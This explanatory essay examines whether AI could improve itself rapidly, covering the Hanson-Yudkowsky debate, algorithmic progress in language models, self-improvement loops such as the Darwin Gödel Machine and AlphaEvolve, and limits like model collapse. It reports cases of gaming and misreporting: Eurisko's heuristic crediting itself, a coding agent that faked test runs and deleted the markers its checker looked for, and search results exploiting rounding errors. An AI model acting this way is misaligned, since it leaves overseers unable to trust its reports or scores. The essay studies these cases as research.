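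The brain is proof that some such algorithm exists, but not that it is easy to find or takes little compute to run. A short genome can still encode details that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to tune. The one-graphics-card estimate also depends on Byrnes's opinions about what computations the brain performs, and no simulation based on an existing theory of the cortex does anything close to what the cortex does.

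Critics ask why nobody has found the algorithm already, given the money at stake. Byrnes answers that some ideas are simple in hindsight but very hard to discover. In 2025 he compared the search to the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that had been open since 1859. It was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. The comparison still supports his point, since the problem went unsolved for a very long time despite large rewards. But the proof counts against his expectation that language models would remain research aids comparable to search engines and software libraries, and so would not find the new algorithm themselves. AI that can help solve a problem that hard could plausibly help find a better learning algorithm too.

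### The case for many parts and much knowledge

The economist Robin Hanson thinks most ability is content, meaning the facts, skills and methods that people accumulate piece by piece. He debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008 on their shared blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts and some later exchanges. Yudkowsky held that an AI able to redesign its own thinking could quickly pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought this depended mainly on whether a few powerful insights into the general architecture of thinking remain to be discovered, and he doubted that they do.

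Hanson compares minds to cities. In 2002 the land in and around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion, mainly because so many people wanted to be near the other people there. Nobody has a deep theory of why the city works so well, or expects a planner to have a flash of insight and design one vastly better than all others. Cities work because people got many details right. Hanson expects minds to be similar, with parts that depend on one another so intricately that they improve best by small changes.

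Hanson also cited Doug Lenat's experience with Eurisko, a 1980s program that could modify its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky admired Eurisko's design, but Lenat concluded that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. Lenat then built Cyc, an enormous collection of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Hanson found Lenat's reasoning plausible, though he conceded in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011) that Cyc still did not learn fast. Yudkowsky thought that facts without the brain's hidden machinery amounted to "only a tape recorder playing back human words".

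The two also disagreed about Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It lost most of its funding a few years later, and the tools never made the team radically productive. Hanson argues that this was because good tools require thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

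Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved too small a part of the work. If a component accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making it 50% better adds only 2.5%. If it accounts for half, the same improvement adds 25%, which is much more likely to lead to further improvements. Engelbart could make it easier to edit a sentence, but he could not alter the brain processes that produce good sentences. An AI might be able to alter the equivalent processes in itself. We would expect Engelbart to fail under either explanation, so his failure does little to show which is right.

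Yudkowsky expected a sudden leap, but he did not think intelligence had a simple core. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002) describes intelligence as "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". It presents the mind as a system of specialised, interdependent parts arranged in five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Yudkowsky compared such a part to the heart, because losing it stops the whole body from working rather than making it slightly less efficient.

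Yudkowsky blamed the failures of early AI on "physics envy", the hope that one discovery would explain all of intelligence, as a single equation can explain many physical events. He argued that knowing that neurons produce intelligence doesn't explain it, just as knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms doesn't tell you how to build one. He thought that neural networks and other popular methods had caught on because each works by itself and is immediately useful, but that none of them could replace a complete design.

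### From apes to humans

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor several million years ago, yet only humans have built computers. Every side in the dispute has to explain how such a large difference in ability arose in such a short time.

The physical differences between human and chimpanzee brains are modest. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky noted that a chimpanzee's brain has about a quarter of the volume of a human one. By his figures, the human brain is three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size, and the prefrontal cortex is six times as large. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, roughly three times the estimate for a chimpanzee and about what one would expect from a primate brain enlarged to that size. Neuron count cannot fully explain the difference in ability, though, because the long-finned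 pilot whale has more than twice as many neocortical neurons as a person.

Yudkowsky inferred that small changes to the design of a mind can produce enormous gains, because humans did not take a thousand times as much evolution as chimpanzees, and four chimpanzees together cannot match one human. He guessed that skill at modelling other minds may have improved self-awareness, which helped language develop, which gave rise to politics, which rewarded quick wits. If evolution can produce such a large gain blindly, AI development might produce another.

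The structure of the cortex is good evidence for part of Byrnes's view. The same layered tissue handles vision, movement and speech, as one would expect if a single learning algorithm can do many jobs. One algorithm could also develop into the 52 distinct areas that anatomists identify on each side of the cortex, which Yudkowsky emphasised in 2002, if those areas receive different inputs. But chimpanzees have a layered cortex too, which is a problem for Byrnes. If it runs much the same algorithm in both species, that algorithm existed for millions of years without producing any science. A simple core may then be necessary for general intelligence but not be what separates people from apes.

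Hanson's explanation is culture. Most of what a chimpanzee learns is lost when it dies, while people pass on what they discover, and language lets them do so far more precisely. Free hands and travel over a wider range gave our ancestors more use for what they learned. Hanson accepts that there was a threshold, because culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it, but he attributes the threshold to the transmission of ideas rather than the architecture of the brain. Humans alone kept the gains because chimpanzees could not copy the advance.

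The timing favours Hanson. Our species is about 300,000 years old, farming began about 12,000 years ago, and modern science is a few centuries old. What people could do grew enormously over that period, though their brains changed little. A physicist's ability to design a reactor comes mostly from what other people worked out.

But a brain must be able to absorb culture. In the twentieth century, psychologists raised several chimpanzees in human homes, surrounded by language, and none of them learned to converse as a young child does. Human children can even create a grammatical language without having grown up with one. Byrnes mentions the deaf children who created Nicaraguan Sign Language. Whatever in a child's brain makes this possible also lets the child learn from the work of earlier generations. Since neither the brain nor the culture achieves much without the other, it makes little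 sense to credit the whole leap to one of them.

Christiano accepted that the leap took place but rejected the inference from it. In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to do science, develop technology or accumulate culture. A simple change that greatly improved those abilities might have been within reach for a long time, with little selection pressure for it. AI developers, by contrast, measure the abilities they want and adopt easy improvements as soon as they find them. They should therefore see a poor version of each valuable ability before they see an excellent one.

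Evolution did not select for scientific ability, which emerged as a side effect of selection for other traits. AI companies select for it directly, so they should see it improve gradually rather than appear suddenly. In the same way, a dog breeder who selects for glossy coats may happen to produce very fast dogs after many generations, while one who breeds the winners of races from the start sees times fall slightly each year.

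This reply seriously weakens the argument from apes, but only if developers know what to measure. Ruthenis worried that language models had gained a lot of skill and knowledge with little training in pursuing goals over long periods. If someone supplied the missing ability, a very capable system might appear suddenly. Developers did learn to measure this ability. They began training models to carry out long tasks, and successive models have managed longer and longer ones.

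### Language models as a test

A transformer applies a short list of operations repeatedly. It turns each token into a list of numbers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then transforms the result. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. Training adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the next token in existing text. Later stages reward it for good answers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote a teaching version, nanoGPT, that defines the model in about 300 lines of code and trains it with about 300 more.

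Systems built on this recipe have progressed from completing sentences to research-level mathematics, using a vast amount of data and further training on problems whose answers a computer can check. This is strong evidence against Yudkowsky's 2002 paper as a guide to building AI, because nobody designed a part for geometry or a level for concepts. But a large model's weights contain an enormous amount of structure, much of which may be specialised parts that depend on one another. Yudkowsky may have been right about what a finished mind is like and wrong that designers would have to plan its parts. Legg's theorem is consistent with this outcome, since the complexity came from the data.

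Hanson can fairly cite the role of data as support. Most of the knowledge in a language model comes from human text, and Byrnes points out that a model trained without any grammatical language would not start producing it. Hanson also observed in 2011 that most AI successes came when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, and the growth of language models fits that pattern well. But Lenat's hand-built store of facts achieved little, while a general learning method that absorbed much the same kind of knowledge from ordinary writing achieved a great deal. Yudkowsky was right that the facts needed machinery, though the machinery turned out to be simpler than he expected.

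The results in mathematics count against Ruthenis's argument that such models have a huge stock of templates but no means of making new ones. Ruthenis gave the example of telling a model that the made-up word "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asking for 3 + vulpnftj. The model answers 2, which Ruthenis took to mean that it fits new information into templates it already has.

A model cannot copy the proof of a famous open problem from its training data. Ruthenis could reply that a system that has read nearly everything can join two distant ideas without forming a new one. That may be true, but much human research also consists of joining distant ideas. If joining ideas can solve the hardest problems in mathematics, then whatever the models still lack matters less for predicting what they can do.

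Byrnes expected the abilities of language models to stop growing near the limits of existing human knowledge, because the models learn mostly by imitation. New mathematics goes beyond those limits, but mathematics is an unusually favourable field because a program can check whether a proof is correct. The test Byrnes proposed was harder to check and much longer. An AI would have to found a company and build it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help.

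One strong piece of evidence also still supports his belief in an undiscovered algorithm. A child hears something like 100 million words by adolescence, while large models train on trillions. People also learn by seeing and acting, so the comparison is rough, but the brain evidently learns much more from each word. Transformers have shown that a simple method can produce very capable models, and a different simple method might match them with much less data and compute.

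### A few large ideas or many small ones

A few large discoveries should account for most progress in AI algorithms if a simple core exists, and many small ones should if Hanson is right. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) examines which pattern holds for language models, relying heavily on measurements by Hans Gundlach and colleagues.

The largest single gain from better learning algorithms came in 2017 and 2018, when the transformer replaced an older type of network called the LSTM. In 2022 researchers corrected a widespread mistake about how large a model should be for a given amount of training. The remaining gains look modest. "Mixture of experts", in which each token uses only part of the network, made training two or three times as efficient. Five other well-known changes together improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. Allowing for changes that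 Gundlach and colleagues left out, Byrnes estimates the total gain since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

Others give much higher figures. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes argues that Epoch AI's method counts old ideas again as models grow. Suppose the transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM for models the size of those in 2018, and 10N times as efficient for models the size of those in 2025. The method would record a tenfold gain over those years even if nobody had improved the transformer.

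Byrnes also calculates that a fourfold annual gain over seven years would come to about 16,000-fold, which he does not find credible. He suspects that Amodei counts some improvements that belong under hardware. But Amodei gave fourfold as the recent rate and cited 1.68-fold for 2020. Byrnes acknowledges that he has never trained a language model, and the measurements he uses stop in mid-2023. His tenfold figure also excludes some of the most important changes, such as training models to reason at length before they answer, because these give models new abilities that a measure of efficiency cannot capture. Total algorithmic progress could therefore be much larger than tenfold.

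The falling cost of training a small model shows that a gain can have many sources. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Seven years later, Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests the following breakdown of the saving, which he chose to fit the total.

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
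| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |

If this is roughly right, the content of the training data contributed most. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from carefully selected educational material.

Amodei's description of progress inside AI companies combines both patterns. Companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes about twofold, and very occasionally about tenfold. About thirteen of the small improvements equal one of the largest. Most discoveries can therefore be small even if a few large ones produce much of the progress.

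An important idea doesn't necessarily cause a large jump when it first appears, either. In 2017 the transformer was a translation system that beat its best rivals by a moderate margin, and its advantage grew over the following years as companies built bigger models. The history of language models thus supports the view that a few simple ideas matter a great deal, but gives much less support to the view that such an idea transforms AI as soon as someone discovers it.

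### How large the jumps would be

The size of a jump in ability depends on how the parts of a mind combine, as well as on how many there are. Suppose a general intelligence needs ten components. If each provides a tenth of its ability, developers will see ten equal steps. If the components are useless except in combination, developers will see no gain until they add the tenth. This is why Yudkowsky could regard the mind as very complex and still expect the largest jump to come when the last essential part is in place.

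The pieces of knowledge Hanson describes are mostly useful separately, so each should add a little. He accepts that AI may eventually far exceed human ability, but expects it to get there through many small gains that spread among many developers. Language models complicate this picture because they can learn an immense number of small pieces in a single training run. Even if people took centuries to accumulate the knowledge, a system with a better method of learning could acquire it in one large step.

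Ruthenis thinks the jump in ability depends on a system's size, knowledge and skills when it becomes general. A small system with little knowledge might become general without anyone noticing. A very large one whose skills lacked only something to direct them could far exceed human ability almost immediately afterward.

Byrnes expects the largest jump, from a method that seems useless to one that outperforms people at nearly everything. He thinks most of the difficulty lies in getting the algorithm to work at all, just as it is hard to build a program that learns chess from nothing to a skilled human level, but easy to improve it from there. If language models had stalled well below human level by the time this happened, the new system would far surpass all other AI. But if they had already surpassed people in most fields, much of its improvement would only bring it level with existing AI.

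## How a self-improvement loop works and where it stalls

The third step of the full argument requires a machine that can find improvements and some reliable way to recognise them. Researchers have been building programs that attempt this since the late 1970s, and nearly all of them follow the same short procedure:

```
start with a system S
repeat:
    propose a change to S
    make a copy of S that includes the change
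    evaluate the copy
    keep the copy if it is good enough; otherwise discard it
```

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one pass through such a loop as a formula:

```
X(k+1) = I(k)( X(k) ; F(k) )
```

Here k counts the rounds, X is whatever the loop changes, and F is feedback on how well X works. I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies the changes. The loop is recursive only if the changes also improve I.

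### What the loop can change

The loop can act on different parts of an AI system, and the choice affects how long each gain lasts.

| What changes | Example | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| An output | A model criticises its draft and rewrites it | Until the task ends |
| The surrounding program | An agent adds a search tool to its own code | Until someone replaces the program |
| The weights | A model trains on its own correct solutions | As long as the model is in use |
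| The training method | Agents find a better mix of training data | Through later models that use the method |
| The evaluator | A system rewrites the tests that define "better" | Through every later decision |

The surrounding program, often called a harness or scaffold, includes the model's instructions, tools and memory, and the code that controls when the model runs. Researchers like changing it because this requires no new training run.

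A single system can work on several parts at once. *EvoTrainer* (2026) describes one that trains successive versions of a model and revises the diagnostic tools it uses to interpret each run.

### Proving each change

The Gödel machine has the strictest evaluator of all. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer that starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, what it knows about its surroundings, and its utility function. A typical utility function is the expected total of all future rewards:

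```
u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + ... + r(T) ]
```

Here t is the present moment, T is the end of the machine's life, and r is the reward at each step.

The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites and tries to prove that making a given rewrite now would yield more utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

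This test is hard to pass because a machine that leaves its code alone will keep searching and may find a better rewrite later, and that prospect counts towards the value of waiting. Suppose a rewrite would make the machine 10% faster but delete the proof searcher. A loop that measured only speed would accept it. A Gödel machine would accept it only with a proof that the extra speed was worth more than all the later rewrites it would give up. For this reason, Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

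In practice such proofs are almost impossible to find. A proof that a search tool would help a program built on a language model would need axioms that predict how the model would behave with the tool. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, but adds that people could not do much in such cases either. Yet engineers routinely adopt unproven changes because they did well in tests. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no implementation was feasible until capable language-model agents arrived, and the best-known of these use tests instead of proofs.

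### Rules that rewrite rules

Eurisko, the program whose lessons Hanson and Yudkowsky disputed, grew out of an earlier one called AM. Lenat gave AM many heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring mathematics, and it progressed from simple ideas about sets to concepts such as prime numbers before it stopped making progress. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attribute this to AM's inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Lenat's remedy was Eurisko, which he presents in *EURISKO* as a program that learns new heuristics. It treated heuristics as another subject to explore.

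Eurisko's most famous success was in a 1981 tournament of a science-fiction game in which players design a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion credits. Eurisko tested designs in simulated battles, and Lenat removed its worse ideas between runs. The resulting fleet of mostly slow, heavily armoured ships won. Lenat won again with Eurisko in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. He gave the program about 40% of the credit for the first victory and himself about 60%.

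Eurisko could reliably test its fleets in simulated battles, but it had no such test for its heuristics. Instead, it kept a running score of how much each one had contributed to valuable discoveries. One of the first heuristics it created soon earned almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that the heuristic searched for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of discoverers.

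Lenat and Brown also explain why the method worked better on mathematics than on heuristics. AM stored its concepts as short Lisp programs, and small edits to them often turn one useful mathematical concept into another. The same kinds of edits almost always made a good heuristic useless. Language models have since greatly reduced this problem, because the edits they propose are far from random.

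### Testing each change

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, in place of a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025) started with a simple coding agent made of a language model and some Python code. The agent had one tool for running commands and another that could edit files only by overwriting them whole.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
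2. A separate model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The copy attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and then more if it does well.
5. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The rule for choosing parents favours agents that score well and have few offspring. An agent that solves a share a of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

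```
w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5)))  ×  1 / (1 + n)
```

and the chance of selection is proportional to the weight. An agent that solves half its tasks and already has four children gets a weight of 0.1. One that solves only 20% but has no children gets 0.047, so the system will still pick it about half as often. This willingness to build on weak agents paid off. The ancestors of the best final agent include two that scored worse than their own parents.

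After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. That run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and learned to attempt a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the share solved from 14.2% to 30.7%.

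To test whether the self-improvement was recursive, Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison in which the original agent made every change. That version also improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off. This is good evidence that the better coding agents were also better at improving agents, though the comparison is not quite clean because the full system cost more than twice as much to run.

The improvements also helped with a different model and on a different benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score.

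Still, much of the gain came from catching up. Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a basic agent, and the best evolved agent roughly matched the best open-source human-designed agent for SWE-bench. The language model's weights never changed, and better tools can only bring out abilities the model already has. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were also fixed.

Later systems loosen some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, because a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. Another successor, Hyperagents, can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

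### Speeding up the next model's training

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, applies the loop to any program that a computer can score. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the results (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Two of Google's Gemini models then propose edits, a faster one that produces many ideas and a stronger one that produces fewer but better ones. The system runs each edited program, stores it with its score, and shows some of these programs to the models as examples in later rounds.

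AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for such matrices since 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of the models it runs on. Training multiplies enormous matrices, which software must split into blocks that suit the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the blocks, measuring each candidate on real chips. Novikov and colleagues then checked the best rule on matrix shapes that had not been used in the search. It made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Finding the rule took days, while engineers used to spend months on such work.

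These figures imply that the operation took up only about a twentieth of training time. AlphaEvolve therefore improved too small a part of the work, as the tools of Engelbart's team did in Yudkowsky's account. Novikov and colleagues call the gains to AlphaEvolve's own infrastructure and models moderate, and report that each pass through that larger loop takes months. Even with no ceiling on improvement, if every pass cut training time by 1% and nothing else changed, halving the time would take 69 passes, or about 35 years at two passes a year.

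But AlphaEvolve can improve many components at once, and it has since been applied well beyond that first set. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that engineers now regularly use the system in designing the company's next AI chips. In two days, it found better rules for managing a cache, a store of frequently used data. Earlier efforts had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Gains of that size may be more common in code that specialists have not already spent years refining.

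People still do much of the work, but at a different stage. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. A mathematician who asks for the densest packing of some shapes may get back a program that exploits rounding errors to let the shapes overlap slightly. The mathematician then has to tighten the scoring rules and run the search again.

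### When the score comes apart from the target

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) at Amazon applied the loop to a training method by letting AI agents run the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers take a model that has learned from general text and make it good at particular tasks. The agents worked for several weeks without human help. They entered the result in a public contest run by the chipmaker NVIDIA, in which models must work out the hidden rule in a logic puzzle and apply it.

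In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from the same human-written training code. One reran the standard recipe to measure how much scores varied by chance. The other seven each explored one kind of change, such as a different mix of data. A ninth agent summarised the results, and a tenth rewrote the search plan for the next round. The agents could see their own internal test score and, between rounds, the contest's public leaderboard.

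| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final score of 0.86 put the system eighth among roughly 4,000 entries. The best human entry had 0.87.

In the third round the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, the model's weakest type. They raised its internal score on those puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, which pushed the overall internal score to a record, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When they then gave equation puzzles less weight in training, the internal score on them fell but the leaderboard score did not. The system concluded that its internal score was no longer a reliable guide. Its instructions for the fourth round were to try changes that might lower that score but raise the leaderboard score.

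Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. That is a little generous, since people had told the system, in permanent instructions, to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores. The agents' own contribution was to work out which puzzles caused the gap and what to do about it. Without the leaderboard, they would have had good reason to prefer the third round's model, with its internal score of 0.93, to the better one that followed.

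The result also comes from a single campaign. The last gains were a hundredth of a point each, and the agents had used the leaderboard to choose their direction, so the final score may be slightly too high. The loop was also not recursive in the sense of Liu and colleagues' formula, because the model that the agents trained did not take over their work. The campaign does show that AI agents can do weeks of post-training work at close to the level of the best human competitors when the task has a clear score.

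### Why the evaluator decides how far the loop goes

A loop can stall while many improvements remain available if its evaluator makes too many mistakes. Suppose the evaluator accepts 90% of real improvements and 10% of all other changes. At first, 250 of every 1,000 proposed changes are improvements, so the loop accepts 225 good changes and 75 bad ones, and the system gets better. Later, when the easy gains have gone, only 50 in 1,000 are improvements, and the same evaluator accepts 45 good changes and 95 bad ones. If a bad change does as much harm as a good one does good, the system is now getting worse, even though 50 of the proposals were improvements. An evaluator that wrongly accepted only one bad change in 1,000 would let through about one of the 950 bad changes, and the system would keep improving.

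Real evaluators do worse than this because their mistakes are not random. A loop searches for high scores, so it tends to find the cases that the evaluator scores too high. Eurisko's credit-claiming heuristic was one such case.

Zhang and colleagues met another problem when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in which the language model reported using a tool that it had not used. The model would write out a fake test run with passing results. To catch this, the researchers had the program insert markers whenever it really used a tool, and a checker looked for markers that the model had copied into its own text. One agent reached a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers from its code, so the checker had nothing to find. Another agent, which had made real progress on the fault, scored 1.67. This cheating occurred even though the researchers had hidden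 the checker's code from the agents, and it was more common when they did not hide it.

Some evaluators are much easier to fool than others. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the survey of 1,250 papers, ranks them from formal proof checkers, the strongest, down to a model's unaided assessment of its own work. It finds that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with stronger evaluators. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a model can make millions of bad attempts and waste only computing time. A software test suite is somewhat weaker, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

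Results are much poorer where quality is a matter of judgement. The survey describes a study in which nine language models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions improved fluency, style and terminology much more than accuracy, and tended to make each text more like the reviser's own writing. Other researchers found that models without outside feedback largely fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make their answers worse. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that loops of self-criticism typically stop helping after a few rounds.

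The natural sciences fall in between. An experiment can settle whether a drug works, but Novikov and colleagues point out that computers can simulate or automate only some experiments, so AlphaEvolve is best suited to mathematics and computing. AI research is also mixed. A program can measure whether a change makes training faster, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction is fruitful.

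A system could also try to improve its evaluator, but then it needs a way to tell whether the new evaluator is better. If it uses the old evaluator to judge, the old one's mistakes can carry over, and if it uses the new one, a lenient evaluator will approve itself. The loop eventually has to rely on something it does not control, such as a proof checker, the outcome of an experiment or the opinion of the people it serves. Some systems develop agents and evaluators together. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe, does so in stages so that the standard stays fixed while agents compete to meet it.

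### Two technical meanings of "open-ended"

Zhang and colleagues call their machine open-ended, citing a 2024 definition by Edward Hughes and colleagues. Under that definition, a system is open-ended to an observer if its products are both novel and learnable. The observer sees the first t products and then tries to predict product number T. The products are novel if, for any fixed t, the observer's prediction error keeps reaching new highs as T increases. They are learnable if, for a fixed T, the error falls as the observer sees more products.

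A clock fails the test because an observer soon learns to predict it perfectly. A machine that prints random digits also fails, because seeing more digits never helps the observer predict the next one. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, as open-ended within Go. Its moves surprised experts, who could then learn from them.

The survey of 1,250 papers distinguishes between bounded and open-ended self-improvement loops. A bounded loop improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. An open-ended loop also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed standard outside itself. AlphaGo is bounded because the rules of Go always determine who won. The Darwin Gödel Machine is also bounded, because its benchmarks never change. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that a truly open-ended process would develop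 its tasks along with its agents.

The two definitions can also conflict in the other direction. A system that kept lowering its own standards until every version got full marks would be open-ended in the survey's sense, but would soon produce nothing that surprised anyone. Whether a system is open-ended in either sense doesn't determine how capable it can become. AlphaGo far surpassed every human player against a fixed standard, and a process could produce endless learnable novelties, such as new styles of wallpaper, without becoming more intelligent.

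### Learning with no outside input

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, a 2024 position paper by Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind, examines how far a self-improvement loop could go in a closed system, which receives no further data or corrections once it has started. Schaul argues that an agent in such a system can master any desired ability if it meets three conditions.

- Its feedback is informative enough and matches what outside observers actually want.
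- Its experience covers a broad enough range of situations.
- It has enough capacity and resources, including compute.

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, comes close to meeting all three for chess. It learned by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules provided perfect feedback, varied play covered a wide range of positions, and Google supplied the computers.

This would be much harder for a closed system that worked on language. Schaul sets aside the third condition, assuming that compute will continue to grow, and concentrates on the other two. A system that learns only from its own writing may drift into an ever narrower range of topics, so it has to keep its experience varied. It also has to generate its own feedback. The people who decide what counts as good are by definition outside the system, so nobody corrects the feedback if it gradually drifts from what they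 want.

Schaul proposes having the system play many "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own rules and scoring. A narrow game is easier to score than general intelligence. But something still has to choose which games are worth playing, and a bad choice can misdirect the whole system. Schaul expects such a system to go far beyond its initial knowledge, limited mainly by time and gradual misalignment, but argues for this without testing it.

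None of the recent systems in this section is closed in Schaul's sense. AlphaEvolve gets new problems and scoring functions from its users, A-Evolve-Training used a public leaderboard, and the Darwin Gödel Machine relied on tasks that programmers had collected. Their results therefore show what loops can do with regular outside help, and AI companies would also use them with such help.

### Bounded services that improve one another

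The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could improve recursively without any single system improving itself. AI development consists of many separate tasks, such as preparing data, designing networks, writing code and testing the results. Drexler imagines AI services that each perform one kind of task, with a defined product, a budget and a deadline. As these services improved, they would speed up the development of new ones, including those that develop AI. Similarly, the machine-tool industry uses lathes to make parts for more precise lathes, without any lathe rebuilding itself.

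Each system in such a process can have a limit while the series keeps improving. Suppose each generation levels off at 1.3 times the ability of the one before. The tenth successor is then about 14 times as capable as the original, and the twentieth about 190 times. If the gain instead halves with every generation, from 30% to 15% to 7.5%, the series levels off at about 1.7 times the starting point. Proof that each AI system has a limit would therefore not show that AI progress as a whole has a limit close to the starting point.

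AlphaEvolve fits Drexler's description well. It performs assigned tasks and then stops, and engineers use the results to build the chips and train the models behind later versions of it. But contrary to what Drexler expected, companies have put most of their effort into a few very general models that they apply to many tasks. Shi and colleagues began with specialised agents for data, training and testing, but errors built up as the agents passed work to one another. They switched to eight identical generalists, which did better. That is only one project, but it suggests that dividing AI research into separate services may be harder than Drexler hoped.

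Drexler's main point does not depend on specialisation, since a general model can also work on limited assignments. But someone or something still has to decide which new services to build and whether they are any good. Drexler expected people to keep that role, with AI services advising them. If the services eventually did most of the judging too, the whole network would be like Schaul's closed system and would need an equally reliable source of feedback.

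## What sets a ceiling, and how high it is

An AI system that improves itself using only its own judgments of its work may stop improving while far better systems remain possible. Researchers have also derived limits on self-improvement from logic, the theory of computation and physics. Each limit depends on a premise about the system, and many of these premises do not hold for a company that runs experiments, hears complaints from users and buys more chips. A limit that does apply may still be so far above human ability that it makes little difference to a takeoff forecast.

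### Training on a model's own output

Suppose a language model writes a large body of text, and its developers train a successor to predict that text. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show that the best possible successor is an exact copy. The average training loss has two parts:

```
average loss = H(Q) + D(Q, R)
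```

Q describes what the old model writes, and R describes what the new one predicts. H(Q) is the unpredictability of the old model's text, and D(Q, R) is the mismatch between the two models. Training can reduce only the mismatch, which has a minimum of zero when R equals Q. More compute can therefore make the new model a more exact copy of the old one, but it can't make the new model more capable than the old one.

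In practice the copy tends to be worse, because developers train on a limited sample. If a phrase makes up one in 1,000 of the old model's outputs, a sample of 1,000 outputs will miss it about 37% of the time. A successor that matches the sample will never produce the phrase, and neither will its successors. Zenil and colleagues calculate this loss for a simple process in which each generation copies the frequencies in N samples from the previous one. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, falls on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. With 1,000 samples, half the diversity is gone after about 690 generations.

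Researchers call this kind of degradation model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported it in *Nature* in 2024 for models trained on text from earlier models. Later work found that developers can prevent it by adding the generated text to the original data instead of replacing the original.

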